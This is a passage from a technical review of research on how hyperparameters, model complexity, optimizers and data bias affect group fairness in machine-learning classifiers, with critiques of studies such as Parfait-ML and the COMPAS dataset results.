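In another experiment, they added random noise to the IQ and SAT scores and tuned all seven classifiers for balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of actual negatives that the model gets right). Underestimation grew with the noise. This experiment is weaker evidence about hyperparameters, because tuning may have chosen different settings at different noise levels. Noise also pulls every applicant's probability of admission towards the average. If few probabilities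 then exceed the cut-off, even the best possible model admits too few people, for the reason Phelps and colleagues give.

Blanzeisky and Cunningham also varied the overall admission rate from 10% to 30% and the disadvantaged group's representation from 10% to 50%. Underestimation was worst when both were lowest. This matches the neural-network experiment, where a strong penalty most harmed the group with the fewest favourable records.

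### Larger models on real data

Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) later tested a much wider range of model complexity in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*. They varied the maximum depth in gradient boosting from 1 to 8 and the number of trees from 1 to 500, both separately and together. They used Adult Census, 20,454 records of law students (to predict who passes the bar exam) and 1,994 records of communities (to predict which have a low crime risk). The models did not receive the protected attributes. For each dataset, they also tried 21 mixes of the two groups in the training data, from 0% to 100% of one group, and averaged the results over ten splits.

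The study measured gaps between groups in true positive rate, true negative rate and AUC. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On Adult, all three gaps between men and women generally shrank as the trees became deeper and more numerous, whatever the mix of groups in the training data. Results for race and age were similar, and overall accuracy also tended to improve. AUC fell moderately in the most complex models, with at least 200 trees and a depth of at least 5, but most of the narrowing in the gaps had happened before models reached that complexity.

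Moving the cut-off might repair some of the 5-tree model's shortfall in Cunningham and Delany's experiment. But AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so moving it could not have narrowed the AUC gap in Borza and colleagues' experiment. On Adult, more complex models seem to have become relatively better at ranking people in the group that simpler models had served worse.

On the law school and crime data, greater complexity usually narrowed at least one of the gaps. In the two exceptions, one in each dataset, it made no significant difference. Borza and colleagues found no case where it appeared to widen the gaps.

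Changing the mix of groups did much less. On Adult it had little effect except when one group was almost or entirely absent. Borza and colleagues offer a formula to explain why extra records may not be enough. For a model with one feature, they derive an expected difference in error between groups 0 and 1 of

√(2/π) × (*σ*₀/√*n*₀ − *σ*₁/√*n*₁)

where *n* is the number of training records from a group and *σ* is the amount of noise in its labels. If group 0's labels are twice as noisy, it needs four times as many records to bring the difference to zero. This helps to explain why equal representation can leave a gap. It does less to explain why complexity closed one, since a deeper tree cannot remove noise from the labels. The better explanation is probably that shallow models were missing real patterns, as the depth-1 tree does in the degree example.

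*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) found the opposite association in lending. The study compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% within twelve months. It defined the disadvantaged group by ethnicity and socioeconomic position, and the models had no access to sensitive attributes.

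| | Logistic regression | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The neural network ranked applicants better than logistic regression but made more unequal decisions. Logistic regression was also unfair, with a ratio well below 0.8 and an equal opportunity difference of 16.5 points. Switching from one to the other changes the patterns the model can represent, the training procedure and the form of regularization all at once. Alcarva's comparison is therefore useful to a bank choosing between the two models, but it cannot show what would happen if the bank kept the network and changed its size or penalty.

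### More features or more records

Adding features is another way to make a model more flexible. In *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, Zhang and Harman (2021) compared this with adding training data. Adding features improved fairness by 38% on average and also improved accuracy. More training data did not improve fairness, and could reduce it further when the feature set was insufficient.

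The degree example helps explain the second result. Suppose the lender does not record degrees. With ten times as many applicants, the model would estimate the average for low earners more precisely, but that average would still be 24%, and the model would still refuse every qualified applicant in group B. Extra records help only if the model has the features and flexibility to distinguish those applicants from other low earners. Borza and colleagues' experiments with different mixes of groups are consistent with this explanation.

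Enlarging the feature set differs from raising `max_features`, which gives a random forest no new information. Zhang and Harman's result agrees with the claim about extra features in Nguyen and colleagues' note, but because it is an average over the datasets studied, it does not rule out harm from a feature like the postcode.

### Loss functions and class weights

This literature seems to lack controlled tests of loss functions and class weights on tabular data, although both could matter a good deal, judging by the arithmetic of the cut-off. Borza and colleagues, for instance, weighted their training records to balance the two outcomes but did not compare these weights with others.

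The closest evidence is on reweighting, a fairness method that typically weights each record by the person's group and outcome. Alcarva found that it raised the disparate impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. But *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting could shift errors onto smaller groups in which the outcome was more common. The paper also notes that reweighting may correct a harm where the labels undercount a group's true cases, for example because doctors screen that group less often for a disease.

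Ordinary class weights cannot target a group this way, so these results don't show how a fourfold weight on approvals would affect a lender's model. But they suggest that a test of class weights would need to include data with different kinds of bias.

### Injecting different biases into the same data

In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) varied the bias in the data directly. They started with more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a large European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They added an artificial protected attribute that divided applicants into groups A and B, and in some experiments they also added other features or altered the labels. Each condition had ten randomly generated versions. They trained the models on six months of applications and tested them on the following two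 months.

The bank blocked any application that the model flagged and tolerated an overall false positive rate of 5%. Pombal and colleagues therefore set each model's cut-off to produce that rate and compared how much fraud each one caught. The table gives the typical result for group A relative to group B.

| Difference between the groups | Result for group A |
| --- | --- |
| Size only | No gap on average, but large gaps by chance in either direction when one group is tiny |
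| A has a higher fraud rate | More honest applicants blocked, less fraud missed |
| Fraud is harder to recognise in A | More honest applicants blocked, more fraud missed |
| Training labels falsely call some honest applicants in A fraudulent | More honest applicants blocked |
| A has twice the fraud rate, but false "honest" labels hide the difference in training | Error rates roughly equal |

The second and third rows need different remedies. Withholding the protected attribute from the model was enough to balance the error rates when the groups differed only in their fraud rates, but it widened the gap in false positive rates when fraud was harder to recognise in group A.

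Of the algorithms tested, random forests were the most robust on fairness in the other conditions, but they became the most unfair and the most variable when fraud was harder to recognise in one group. A bank that chose random forests for their fairness on one dataset could find them the least fair option on another.

Pombal and colleagues use an identity from earlier work to explain why the second row shows errors moving in opposite directions. In each group,

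false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

where *p* is the group's fraud rate and precision is the share of flagged applications that really are fraudulent. Suppose that fraud rates are 2% in group A and 1% in group B, and that the model has the same precision and true positive rate in both. Group A's false positive rate must then be about twice as high. Unless the model makes no false accusations at all, no hyperparameter can equalise all three quantities while the fraud rates differ.

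The study by Pombal and colleagues provides only indirect evidence about single settings. For each of six algorithms, they drew 50 random configurations and reported the one that caught the most fraud in each version of the data. This sensibly imitates how a bank would choose a model, but it doesn't show how depth or penalty strength alone interacts with each bias.

### Whether the type of bias explains the conflict

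The fraud experiments make it plausible that data bias explains some of the conflicting results, and the one-setting experiments fit that idea reasonably well. In Blanzeisky and Cunningham's synthetic data, nobody has falsified the admissions labels, so a more flexible model can learn only true patterns and noise. The Adult dataset is less clear-cut. Cunningham and Delany see clear negative legacy in it, but its labels are people's incomes rather than a manager's opinion of what they deserve, so a flexible model can find real evidence about high-earning women. Both cases resemble the degree example more than the postcode example.

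The choice of measure may be enough to explain why some studies point the other way. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* found shallow trees less unfair on a prediction task much like Adult's, so a difference in data bias is not the obvious explanation. Its measure of unequal treatment gave nearly the same result with two types of second model, but unlike Borza and colleagues' measures, it does not compare error rates.

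Alcarva's main comparison uses the disparate impact ratio, which can get worse while errors become more equal. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for loans, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay.

| | Simple model | Flexible model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved in A | 50 (40 would repay) | 60 (54 would repay) |
| Approved in B | 30 (15 would repay) | 28 (25 would repay) |
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
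| Equal opportunity difference | 17 points | 7 points |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The flexible model approves more of the borrowers who would repay in both groups and narrows the gap between the groups. It also stops approving many people in group B who would default, which lowers the ratio. A lender could reasonably prefer either result, depending on whether it thinks the recorded difference in repayment results from unfair treatment.

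Even error-based measures are hard to compare across datasets. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) found that the rarity of the positive outcome affects equal opportunity more than it affects accuracy equality, which compares the share of correct predictions in each group. Positives make up about 45% of the COMPAS records and 24% of Adult, so some of the difference between fairness gaps reported on the two datasets may come from these rates and not from the models.

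Bad labels are the hardest issue to settle with real data. In the postcode example, a model that reproduced every recorded label would have an EOD of zero and still reject 50 of the 80 truly qualified applicants in group B. This is a particular concern for COMPAS because its labels record rearrests within two years, which are an imperfect measure of whether someone committed another crime.

To test directly whether data bias is the explanation, researchers could inject each of the biases Pombal and colleagues studied into the same data, vary only the depth or the penalty, as Blanzeisky and Cunningham did, and measure errors against labels they know to be correct. If it is, extra depth should narrow the gap where a group's evidence is scarce and widen it where the training labels are wrong.

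## Searches across whole configuration spaces

Experiments that change one setting at a time can miss combinations that matter. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues let every setting vary at once. Their tool, Parfait-ML, searches for the fairest and least fair configurations that are about as accurate as an algorithm's default, then looks for the settings that distinguish the fairer configurations from the less fair ones.

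They ran it on five scikit-learn algorithms: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and discriminant analysis. A support vector machine draws the boundary that separates the two outcomes by the widest possible margin. Discriminant analysis fits a bell curve to the features of the records with each outcome, then predicts the outcome whose curve better fits a person's features. The number of settings ranges from 11 for discriminant analysis to 18 for random forests.

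The four datasets gave six tasks, because Adult Census and COMPAS each allow a comparison by sex and another by race. For each of the 30 pairings of algorithm and task, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues ran three versions of the search for four hours each, and repeated every run ten times. They trained each model on 75% of the records and measured accuracy, EOD and AOD on the other 25%. The public code splits the data the same way every time, so the search varies between repeats while the training and test records stay the same.

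### How the search works

The main version of the search goes through these steps:

1. Train the algorithm with its default configuration and record the accuracy and the gaps.
2. Pick a "parent" from the list of promising configurations, favouring recent ones. With *n* configurations on the list, the *i*-th has probability 2*i* ÷ (*n*(*n* + 1)), so on a list of four the newest has a 40% chance and the oldest 10%.
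3. Mutate the parent by changing one setting, for example by raising the maximum depth by one.
4. Train a model with the new configuration and score it.
5. Discard it if its accuracy is more than one percentage point below the default's. Otherwise, add it to the list if it extends either of two frontiers, then return to step 2.

The fair frontier is the ordinary Pareto frontier. The unfair frontier consists of configurations that no other configuration beats on both accuracy and unfairness. Suppose the default has an accuracy of 84% and an EOD of 5 points, and a mutation has 83.5% and 20 points. The default is more accurate and fairer, so the mutation is not on the fair frontier. The mutation does extend the unfair frontier, because no configuration on the list is both more accurate and less fair.

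Another version of the search samples configurations at random instead of generating them from parents. The third, called gray-box, also keeps any configuration that makes the library follow a new path through its code. This addition did not help. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues suggest this is because the unfairness comes from the choice of settings, not from mistakes in the library's code.

Mutation made the most difference for decision trees. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, random sampling found an average spread of 41 points between the lowest and highest EOD, while the two versions with mutation found 53 and 55. Random sampling produced only 158 valid trees in four hours, presumably because most random trees fell below the accuracy limit, while the versions with mutation produced several thousand.

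The public script for the gray-box search, *main_coverage.py*, differs from this description. It records every configuration that passes the accuracy limit, but it adds one as a parent only when AOD reaches a new high or the code takes a new path. The script therefore searches for unfair configurations and finds fair ones incidentally. It also mutates the stored parent instead of a copy, so it loses the original configuration.

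The recorded results are still real measurements, since the script trains and scores each configuration before recording it. But the search may have missed more extreme results, especially at the fair end. This probably mattered little for random forests on the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute, because random sampling, which has no preferred direction, found almost the same spread in EOD (27.6 points) as the gray-box search (27.3 points).

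### How far the gap moves

The table gives the results for Adult by sex. EOD is in percentage points, and the last column covers only configurations within one point of the best accuracy found.

| Algorithm | Default accuracy | Accuracy of all kept | Default EOD | EOD of all kept | EOD of the most accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 80.5% | 79.6–81.1% | 9.7 | 0.1–23.0 | 0.1–23.0 |
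| Random forest | 84.0% | 83.0–85.7% | 5.4 | 4.8–32.3 | 7.5–23.0 |
| Support vector machine | 66.5% | 65.6–81.3% | 18.5 | 0.0–29.5 | 0.0–17.7 |
| Decision tree | 80.2% | 79.2–84.9% | 3.3 | 0.2–50.2 | 5.5–18.1 |
| Discriminant analysis | not given | 79.1–80.2% | not given | 0.0–24.0 | 0.0–13.7 |

For the random forest, the best configuration narrows the default's gap by 0.6 points and the worst widens it by 26.9. A developer who changes a forest's settings without measuring the gap therefore risks a large increase for a small possible reduction. Some of this asymmetry is unavoidable, because a default gap of 5.4 points can shrink by only 5.4, while there is no comparable limit on how much it can grow.

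Tuning for accuracy alone would also have made the forest less fair. The most accurate configurations reached 85.7%, and those within a point of that had EODs from 7.5 to 23.0 points, all above the default. The decision tree shows the same pattern, with an EOD of 3.3 points at the default and at least 5.5 among the most accurate trees.

Logistic regression's EOD varied more widely in both directions, from almost zero to 23 points, while its accuracy changed by only 1.5 points. Accuracy therefore gave almost no indication of the EOD.

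### Which settings recur

To explain these ranges, Parfait-ML groups the configurations into two or three clusters by accuracy and AOD. It then trains a decision tree, at most three questions deep, to predict a configuration's cluster from its settings. Training selects the questions that best separate the clusters, such as "does the forest consider all features at each split?"

For forests trained on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, two clusters of configurations had similar accuracy but very different AOD. The explanatory tree separated them by `max_features` and by `min_weight_fraction_leaf`, the smallest share of the training records that a leaf may hold. Gaps were larger in forests that considered only some of the features at each split and in forests with a high minimum leaf share.

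Six tasks, three search methods and ten repeats gave 180 explanatory trees for each algorithm. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues counted how often each setting appeared.

| Algorithm | Setting | Trees, out of 180 | Datasets, out of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | `max_features` | 170 | 4 |
| Random forest | minimum leaf share | 160 | 4 |
| Decision tree | `max_features` | 114 | 4 |
| Decision tree | minimum leaf share | 114 | 4 |
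| Logistic regression | solver | 175 | 4 |
| Logistic regression | tolerance | 53 | 3 |
| Logistic regression | intercept | 50 | 3 |
| Discriminant analysis | tolerance | 141 | 4 |
| Support vector machine | `degree` | 53 | 3 |

The leaf share plausibly affects fairness through the same mechanism as in the degree example. High-income women make up about 4% of Adult. If every leaf must hold at least 10% of the records, a leaf containing only women cannot have a majority of high earners, so the tree predicts a low income for everyone in it. Women can then get a favourable prediction only in leaves they share with men. Collecting more data would help if the minimum were a fixed count, but it does not help with a minimum share, because the required leaf size grows with the dataset.

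Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues see their `max_features` result as consistent with Zhang and Harman's finding that too few features make models less fair. But Zhang and Harman changed which features were in the data, so the forests in the degree example are a closer parallel to the `max_features` result.

The solver in logistic regression is the routine that finds the weights. For a given penalty, different solvers should find nearly the same weights, because the loss has a single lowest point. A large solver effect suggests that some solvers stopped before reaching that point. The tolerance determines when training stops, and the solver called saga often gave small gaps once the search had adjusted the tolerance. Saga converges slowly when features have very different scales, as age and capital gains do in Adult, and the public script does not rescale features unless the user asks. Early stopping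 may therefore explain the solver effect, and a developer who rescales the features might not see it.

The results for the other two algorithms provide little general guidance. In discriminant analysis, the tolerance appeared often, but the values associated with a large gap varied by task. For support vector machines, only `degree` passed the threshold, and barely. The label may be a mistake, because `degree` normally sets the power of a curved boundary, and Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues cite the linear version, which has a straight one.

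The counts also need some discounting. The 180 trees fall into six groups of 30, and the trees in each group describe the same task on the same split, so 170 appearances are closer to six observations than to 170. Accuracy also helps define the clusters, so a setting can appear because it separates accurate configurations from less accurate ones.

### The formula and the groups

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues print a formula for the true positive rate that divides by the size of the whole group instead of the number of people in it with the favourable outcome. In the lending example, this would give 80/200 = 40% for group A and 24/100 = 24% for group B, an EOD of 16 points instead of 20. Even a perfect model would have an EOD of 10 points, because more people in group A repay. Their formula for the false positive rate has the same error, and Robles Herrera, Monjezi and colleagues (2024) repeat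 both formulas in their follow-up, *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations*.

The results use the correct definition, because *main_coverage.py* takes both rates from the Fairlearn toolkit, which divides by the right number. The published figures also suggest this. Only about 30% of the men in Adult have high incomes, so under the printed formula no group's rate could exceed about 30%. No gap between groups could then exceed about 30 points, but the decision tree's maximum gap was 50.2 points.

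The code compares narrower groups than the paper describes. For race on Adult, the paper compares white people with everyone else, but the script compares white people with Black people. For age on Bank Marketing, the script compares two age brackets and leaves out the rest. A comment beside the code for the age comparison lists figures for four pairs of brackets, from 0.05 to 0.89, and the script uses the pair with 0.89. The comment doesn't name the measure, but the figures suggest that the choice of brackets mattered a good deal.

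### What "auto" meant

The finding about `max_features` depends on what its value "auto" meant. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues group "auto" with the value that considers every feature. They used scikit-learn 0.22.1, in which "auto" had different meanings for the forest classifier, which predicts categories, and the forest regressor, which predicts numbers. According to a discussion of the library's defaults, reposted by Lightrun as *Reconsider default of `max_features` of RandomForestRegressor*, the developers had changed "auto" to the square root of the number of features for the classifier but not for the regressor.

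Several signs indicate that Parfait-ML used the regressor. The paper cites the regressor's manual page for its forest and gives the forest 18 settings, the number listed for scikit-learn's *RandomForestRegressor*. The commands for reproducing the forest results in Parfait-ML's public repository also use an algorithm named "TreeRegressor". In the regressor, "auto" means all features, so the paper's grouping is right for the forest it tested.

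When a yes-or-no outcome is coded as 0 and 1, a regressor's usual rule for choosing a split, reducing the variance, picks the same splits as a classifier's usual rule. So the result should carry over to a classifier that considers all the features.

This result does not carry over to a classifier with default settings, because the default considers only the square root of the number of features at each split, one of the restrictive values that Parfait-ML linked to larger gaps. With 14 features, that is three per split after rounding down, while the forest with an EOD of 5.4 considered all 14. A developer who relies on the defaults may start with a less fair model than the table suggests, and would have to set `max_features` to `None` to match it.

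### Models that approve everyone

Some of the zero gaps on German Credit may come from classifiers that approve everyone, which leaves no gap between groups. Several results have an accuracy of exactly 70.4%, or 176 correct predictions for the 250 people in the held-out quarter. About 70% of the people in the full dataset are good credit risks, so approving everyone would give about the same accuracy.

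In the comparisons with other methods, five results combine an accuracy of 70.4% with an EOD of zero, and none of them varied over ten repeats. Two come from a support vector machine and a decision tree tuned by Parfait-ML, two from the same algorithms after Parfait-ML was combined with another bias-reduction method, and one from a logistic regression tuned by a rival tool. Constant classifiers would produce exactly this pattern. The accuracy alone would be weak evidence of them, because a random forest in the same comparison also scored 70.4% but had an EOD of 8.3 points.

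*main_coverage.py* would not exclude them, because it checks only whether accuracy is at most one point below the default's. On German Credit, the default support vector machine was 62.8% accurate and the default decision tree 66.0%. Approving everyone is more accurate than either, so the search counts it as an improvement in both accuracy and fairness.

The lowest accuracy that each search kept shows where else this could have happened. The Adult figures are for the comparison by sex. In Bank Marketing, about 88.3% of the customers did not subscribe.

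| | Adult | German Credit | Bank Marketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant classifier | 76% | 70.4% | 88.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.6% | 73.6% | 88.1% |
| Random forest | 83.0% | 73.2% | 89.0% |
| Support vector machine | 65.6% | 59.3% | 88.6% |
| Decision tree | 79.2% | 65.4% | 87.1% |
| Discriminant analysis | 79.1% | 72.8% | 81.1% |

A constant classifier could pass wherever the lowest accuracy is below the figure in the first row. This affects support vector machines on Adult and German Credit, decision trees on German Credit and Bank Marketing, and logistic regression and discriminant analysis on Bank Marketing. It does not affect the random forest on any dataset.

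EOD varied much less among accurate models. Across all the decision trees kept on German Credit, it ranged from 0 to 47.5 points. Among those within a point of the best accuracy, it ranged from 10.8 to 12.1, compared with 13.4 for the default. Tuning could make an accurate tree slightly fairer than the default, but most of the gap remained.

### The COMPAS results

On the COMPAS dataset, the best accuracy was 97.1% for all five algorithms, which is much higher than would be expected for predicting whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica collected these records when it investigated a commercial risk score, also called COMPAS. According to the counts in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019), sorting defendants into low and higher risk by that score is correct about 65% of the time.

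The same paper contains a likely explanation. ProPublica's file covers 7,214 people, the same number that Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues report. It has one column for whether a person reoffended within two years and another for whether they reoffended at any time before data collection ended.

| | Did not reoffend within two years | Reoffended within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not recorded as reoffending at any time | 3,743 | 0 |
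| Recorded as reoffending at some time | 220 | 3,251 |

The two columns disagree for only 220 of 7,214 people, so a model that copied the "at any time" column would be right 96.95% of the time. That is very close to 97.1%, and it would explain why five quite different algorithms reached the same ceiling.

The fairness gaps are also consistent with copying the column. A model that did so would identify everyone who reoffended within two years, in every group, and its only errors would be false alarms about the other 220. If reoffending is the positive outcome, its EOD would be exactly zero, while its AOD could be above zero because false alarms may be more common in one group. The most accurate models had an EOD of 0.0 and an AOD of about 1.5 points. These results match only if reoffending is the positive outcome, although the paper's table lists not reoffending as the favourable label. Robles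 Herrera and colleagues also noticed that the gap in true positive rates on COMPAS was zero for many configurations.

The file has another flaw that reveals outcomes, but it is too small to explain the result. Barenstein found that, among people screened after 1 April 2014, ProPublica had kept 998 who reoffended and dropped those who did not. The screening date alone therefore identifies these reoffenders, but predicting that only they would reoffend is just 69% accurate. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, warns of both this leakage and redundant variables in ProPublica's release.

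*main_coverage.py* does not remove columns that reveal the outcome, so any such column in the data file would reach the model. The evidence that the file includes one is indirect, but no other explanation fits the numbers nearly as well.

A leaked column would make the COMPAS gaps uninformative about real predictions of reoffending. It would also artificially inflate the importance of `max_features`. With 28 features and the square root setting, a forest samples five features at each split, so each sample would have less than a one in five chance of including the leaked column. The column would always be available to forests that use every feature at each split.

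### The results that pass these checks

Without COMPAS, the two forest settings recur on three datasets instead of four, and constant classifiers affect none of the three. The evidence for decision trees is weaker. A tree whose leaves must each hold more than half of the records cannot split, so it gives everyone the same prediction. On German Credit and Bank Marketing, the minimum leaf share may therefore have appeared in the explanatory trees because it separated these constant classifiers from the rest, so only the Adult results clearly support its effect on fairness.

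The support vector machine's reported default accuracies on Bank Marketing and COMPAS are identical to the random forest's. On Bank Marketing, the search also kept support vector machine models more than a percentage point below the reported default, although its rule was to exclude such models. Someone probably copied the default accuracies from the wrong rows.

Besides Adult by sex, six pairings pass both checks and have a reported default. EOD is again in points.

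| Algorithm and task | Default | All kept | Most accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest, Adult by race | 8.6 | 4.5–17.3 | 4.8–15.5 |
| Random forest, German Credit by sex | 11.6 | 0.0–24.3 | 1.9–9.8 |
| Random forest, Bank Marketing by age | 1.2 | 0.0–5.5 | 0.0–5.3 |
| Logistic regression, Adult by race | 9.9 | 0.3–21.0 | 1.5–15.7 |
| Logistic regression, German Credit by sex | 17.1 | 0.3–24.6 | 1.5–14.5 |
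| Decision tree, Adult by race | 7.2 | 0.4–38.1 | 4.5–16.8 |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. On Bank Marketing, even the worst forest had an EOD of only 5.5 points. On German Credit, all of the most accurate forests and logistic regressions had a smaller gap than the default, but the held-out data included only 250 people, so chance could account for a good part of this result. By contrast, tuning the forest for accuracy on Adult widened the gap by sex.

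Robles Herrera and colleagues tested whether the gap can be predicted from the settings. They ran Parfait-ML on each of the 30 pairings, recorded the settings and AOD of every configuration, and trained models on 80% of these records to predict AOD for the rest. They judged the predictions by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average AOD. Their best method, which averages many regression trees, reached an *R*² of at least 0.95 on 12 of the 30 pairings.

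That figure calls for some caution because six of the 12 cases use COMPAS and a seventh is the support vector machine on German Credit. For random forests on the other three datasets, *R*² ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. The search also creates many configurations by changing one setting of an earlier one, so the test records include configurations very similar to those in the training records. The predictions may be worse for configurations unlike any already tried.

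A second experiment avoids the problem with COMPAS. Robles Herrera and colleagues repeated the exercise on census income data from 2014, 2015 and 2018, fitting a new predictor for each year, algorithm and protected attribute. *R*² was at least 0.8 in 28 of 30 cases. A developer who has already trained many configurations on a given dataset could therefore estimate the gap for similar ones before training them.

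## Experiments on neural networks

None of the five algorithms that Parfait-ML searched was a neural network. A network passes its inputs through layers of adjustable weights, and developers choose both how to arrange the layers and how to train them. This gives them several settings that decision trees lack:

- The optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights.
- The learning rate sets the size of those changes.
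- Batch size is the number of training records the network processes before each change.
- Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, much as a ridge penalty does.
- Training length is usually counted in epochs, which are full passes through the training data.
- Architecture is the type, number and arrangement of the layers.

The optimizer and the learning rate are hard to study separately, because different optimizers need different rates. For example, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two common optimizers on text classifiers, using a learning rate of 10⁻³ for one and 10⁻⁵ for the other. If both had the same rate, the comparison might mostly show which optimizer that rate suited. Batch size and training length are also linked, because in one epoch a network with a batch size of 32 updates its weights 32 times as often as one with a batch size of 1,024.

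### Image studies from 2022

Two early studies tested such choices on image networks that are now dated. Hall and colleagues built a simple classification task with a controlled amount of bias in the data. How much a network amplified this bias was related to its capacity, meaning how complex a pattern it can represent. Amplification also varied greatly during training, so stopping at a different epoch could change the result. It occurred mainly when an image's group was easier to recognise than its class, so a result for one task may not apply to another.

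In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) studied face identification, where a network converts each photograph into a list of numbers and matches the photographs whose lists are closest. They trained 29 architectures in 355 runs, varying the optimizer, the learning rate and the loss function. They measured fairness by rank disparity, the difference between the average rank for men and the average rank for women. A photograph's rank is the number of photographs of other people that are closer to it than a photograph of the same person, so a rank of zero means a correct match.

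Accuracy did not predict this gap well. Among models with error rates below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.113 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 0.291 on the larger VGGFace2. The best training settings depended on the architecture. On CelebA, one architecture did best with the ArcFace loss function and either of two optimizers, while another did best with one particular optimizer and either of the other two loss functions.

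Dooley and colleagues then searched for architectures and training settings together, trying to reduce both error and rank disparity. They started from the architecture with the lowest error and allowed nine options for each of three operations in its repeating block, which gives 9³ = 729 architectures. The search found three promising ones for CelebA. On test photographs, these had error rates of 3% to 4%, and both their error and their rank disparity were lower than those of every earlier model with an error rate below 10%. One earlier model remained on the Pareto frontier, but its error rate was 13%.

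Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in the architectures. Their results show that architecture matters when the data stay the same, but not how much of the gap would remain with different data. Some of the spread in the first comparison may also have been due to chance, because when they retrained the better models from three random starting points, the results for a few architectures varied widely.

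### How optimizers treat rare patterns

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest common optimizer, adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Suppose one weight captures a pattern found in most training records and has a gradient of 0.9, while another captures a pattern found only in a small group and has a gradient of 0.1. SGD changes the first weight nine times as much as the second.

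Adaptive optimizers, such as RMSProp, Adagrad, Adam and its variant AdamW, divide each gradient by a measure of its past size. Both weights then change by similar amounts, so the network may learn the small group's pattern sooner. Muon, a newer optimizer, does something similar for whole weight matrices.

*Some Optimizers are More Equal* (2025) analysed the random path that training follows and found that the choice of optimizer influences group fairness, particularly when the groups are very unequal in size. In its experiments, Adam and RMSProp were mostly fairer than SGD, even after tuning.

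In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) studied cases where nobody knows which records belong to the minority. Training can begin with a phase in which every step helps the majority, whichever records form the minority. They derived upper limits on the length of this phase that depend on *ψ*, which is roughly the minority's share of the records multiplied by how sharply its errors respond to the weights.

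| Idealised method | Practical counterpart | Limit grows in proportion to | Effect of cutting *ψ* to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | SGD | 1/*ψ*² | 100 times as long |
| Sign descent | Adam | 1/*ψ* | 10 times as long |
| Spectral descent | Muon | 1/*ψ* | 10 times as long |

These limits do not prove that Adam will respond to a minority before SGD does on any particular problem. When Lezane and colleagues measured the times in simple regressions on two datasets, the advantage of sign descent grew as *ψ* shrank. According to the limits, cutting *ψ* to a tenth should make this advantage ten times as large, but the fitted formulas imply about eight times on one dataset and only about 2.3 times on the other.

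They also trained networks with the practical optimizers. One network learned to distinguish lodgepole pine forest from all other types. The hidden minority was aspen, which made up 1.6% of the records. Early in training, AdamW was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than SGD on aspen (63.9% against 51.4%) but only 2.7 points more accurate on the majority.

In another test, on small photographs, they made cars artificially rare. The table gives average accuracy over the first 30 iterations.

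| | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 86.0% | 91.8% | 96.5% |
| Other classes | 92.9% | 95.5% | 98.4% |
| Gap | 6.9 points | 3.6 points | 1.9 points |

After 40 iterations, accuracy had reached 99% for both cars and the other classes, so the optimizer affected only how soon the network learned the rare class. In such a case, a developer could close the gap by training longer. The optimizer matters more when training is short, or when a developer stops it early to prevent overfitting. However, none of these minorities is a group of people, and more training may not make the hardest cases in a real group learnable.

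### A benchmark of training choices

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, February 2026) compared several of these settings on the same seven image datasets. Its standard network was ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier that had already learned general visual features from other photographs.

The table shows the smallest and largest gap, in percentage points, as one type of setting varied. The gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups, or in AUC for the two skin-disease datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k. The experiments used four optimizers, six batch sizes from 32 to 1,024, and four depths from 18 to 101 layers.

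| Dataset | Groups compared | Optimizer | Batch size | Depth | Optimizer with the smallest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Sex | 6.8–7.9 | 6.7–7.0 | 6.8–7.2 | SGD |
| UTKFace | Race | 2.3–3.6 | 1.7–2.8 | 2.0–2.3 | Adam |
| FairFace | Sex | 0.6–1.9 | 0.7–1.8 | 0.6–0.9 | AdamW |
| Facet | Sex | 4.2–6.8 | 4.3–5.7 | 4.3–5.6 | Adam |
| HAM10000 | Age | 3.4–5.3 | 3.8–5.8 | 4.1–5.5 | AdamW |
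| Fitz17k | Skin type | 2.1–3.5 | 2.6–3.2 | 2.4–3.6 | AdamW |
| Waterbirds | Background | 1.4–3.6 | 2.2–4.7 | 2.9–3.9 | Adagrad |

Waterbirds contains pictures of birds against land or water, so its groups are not groups of people.

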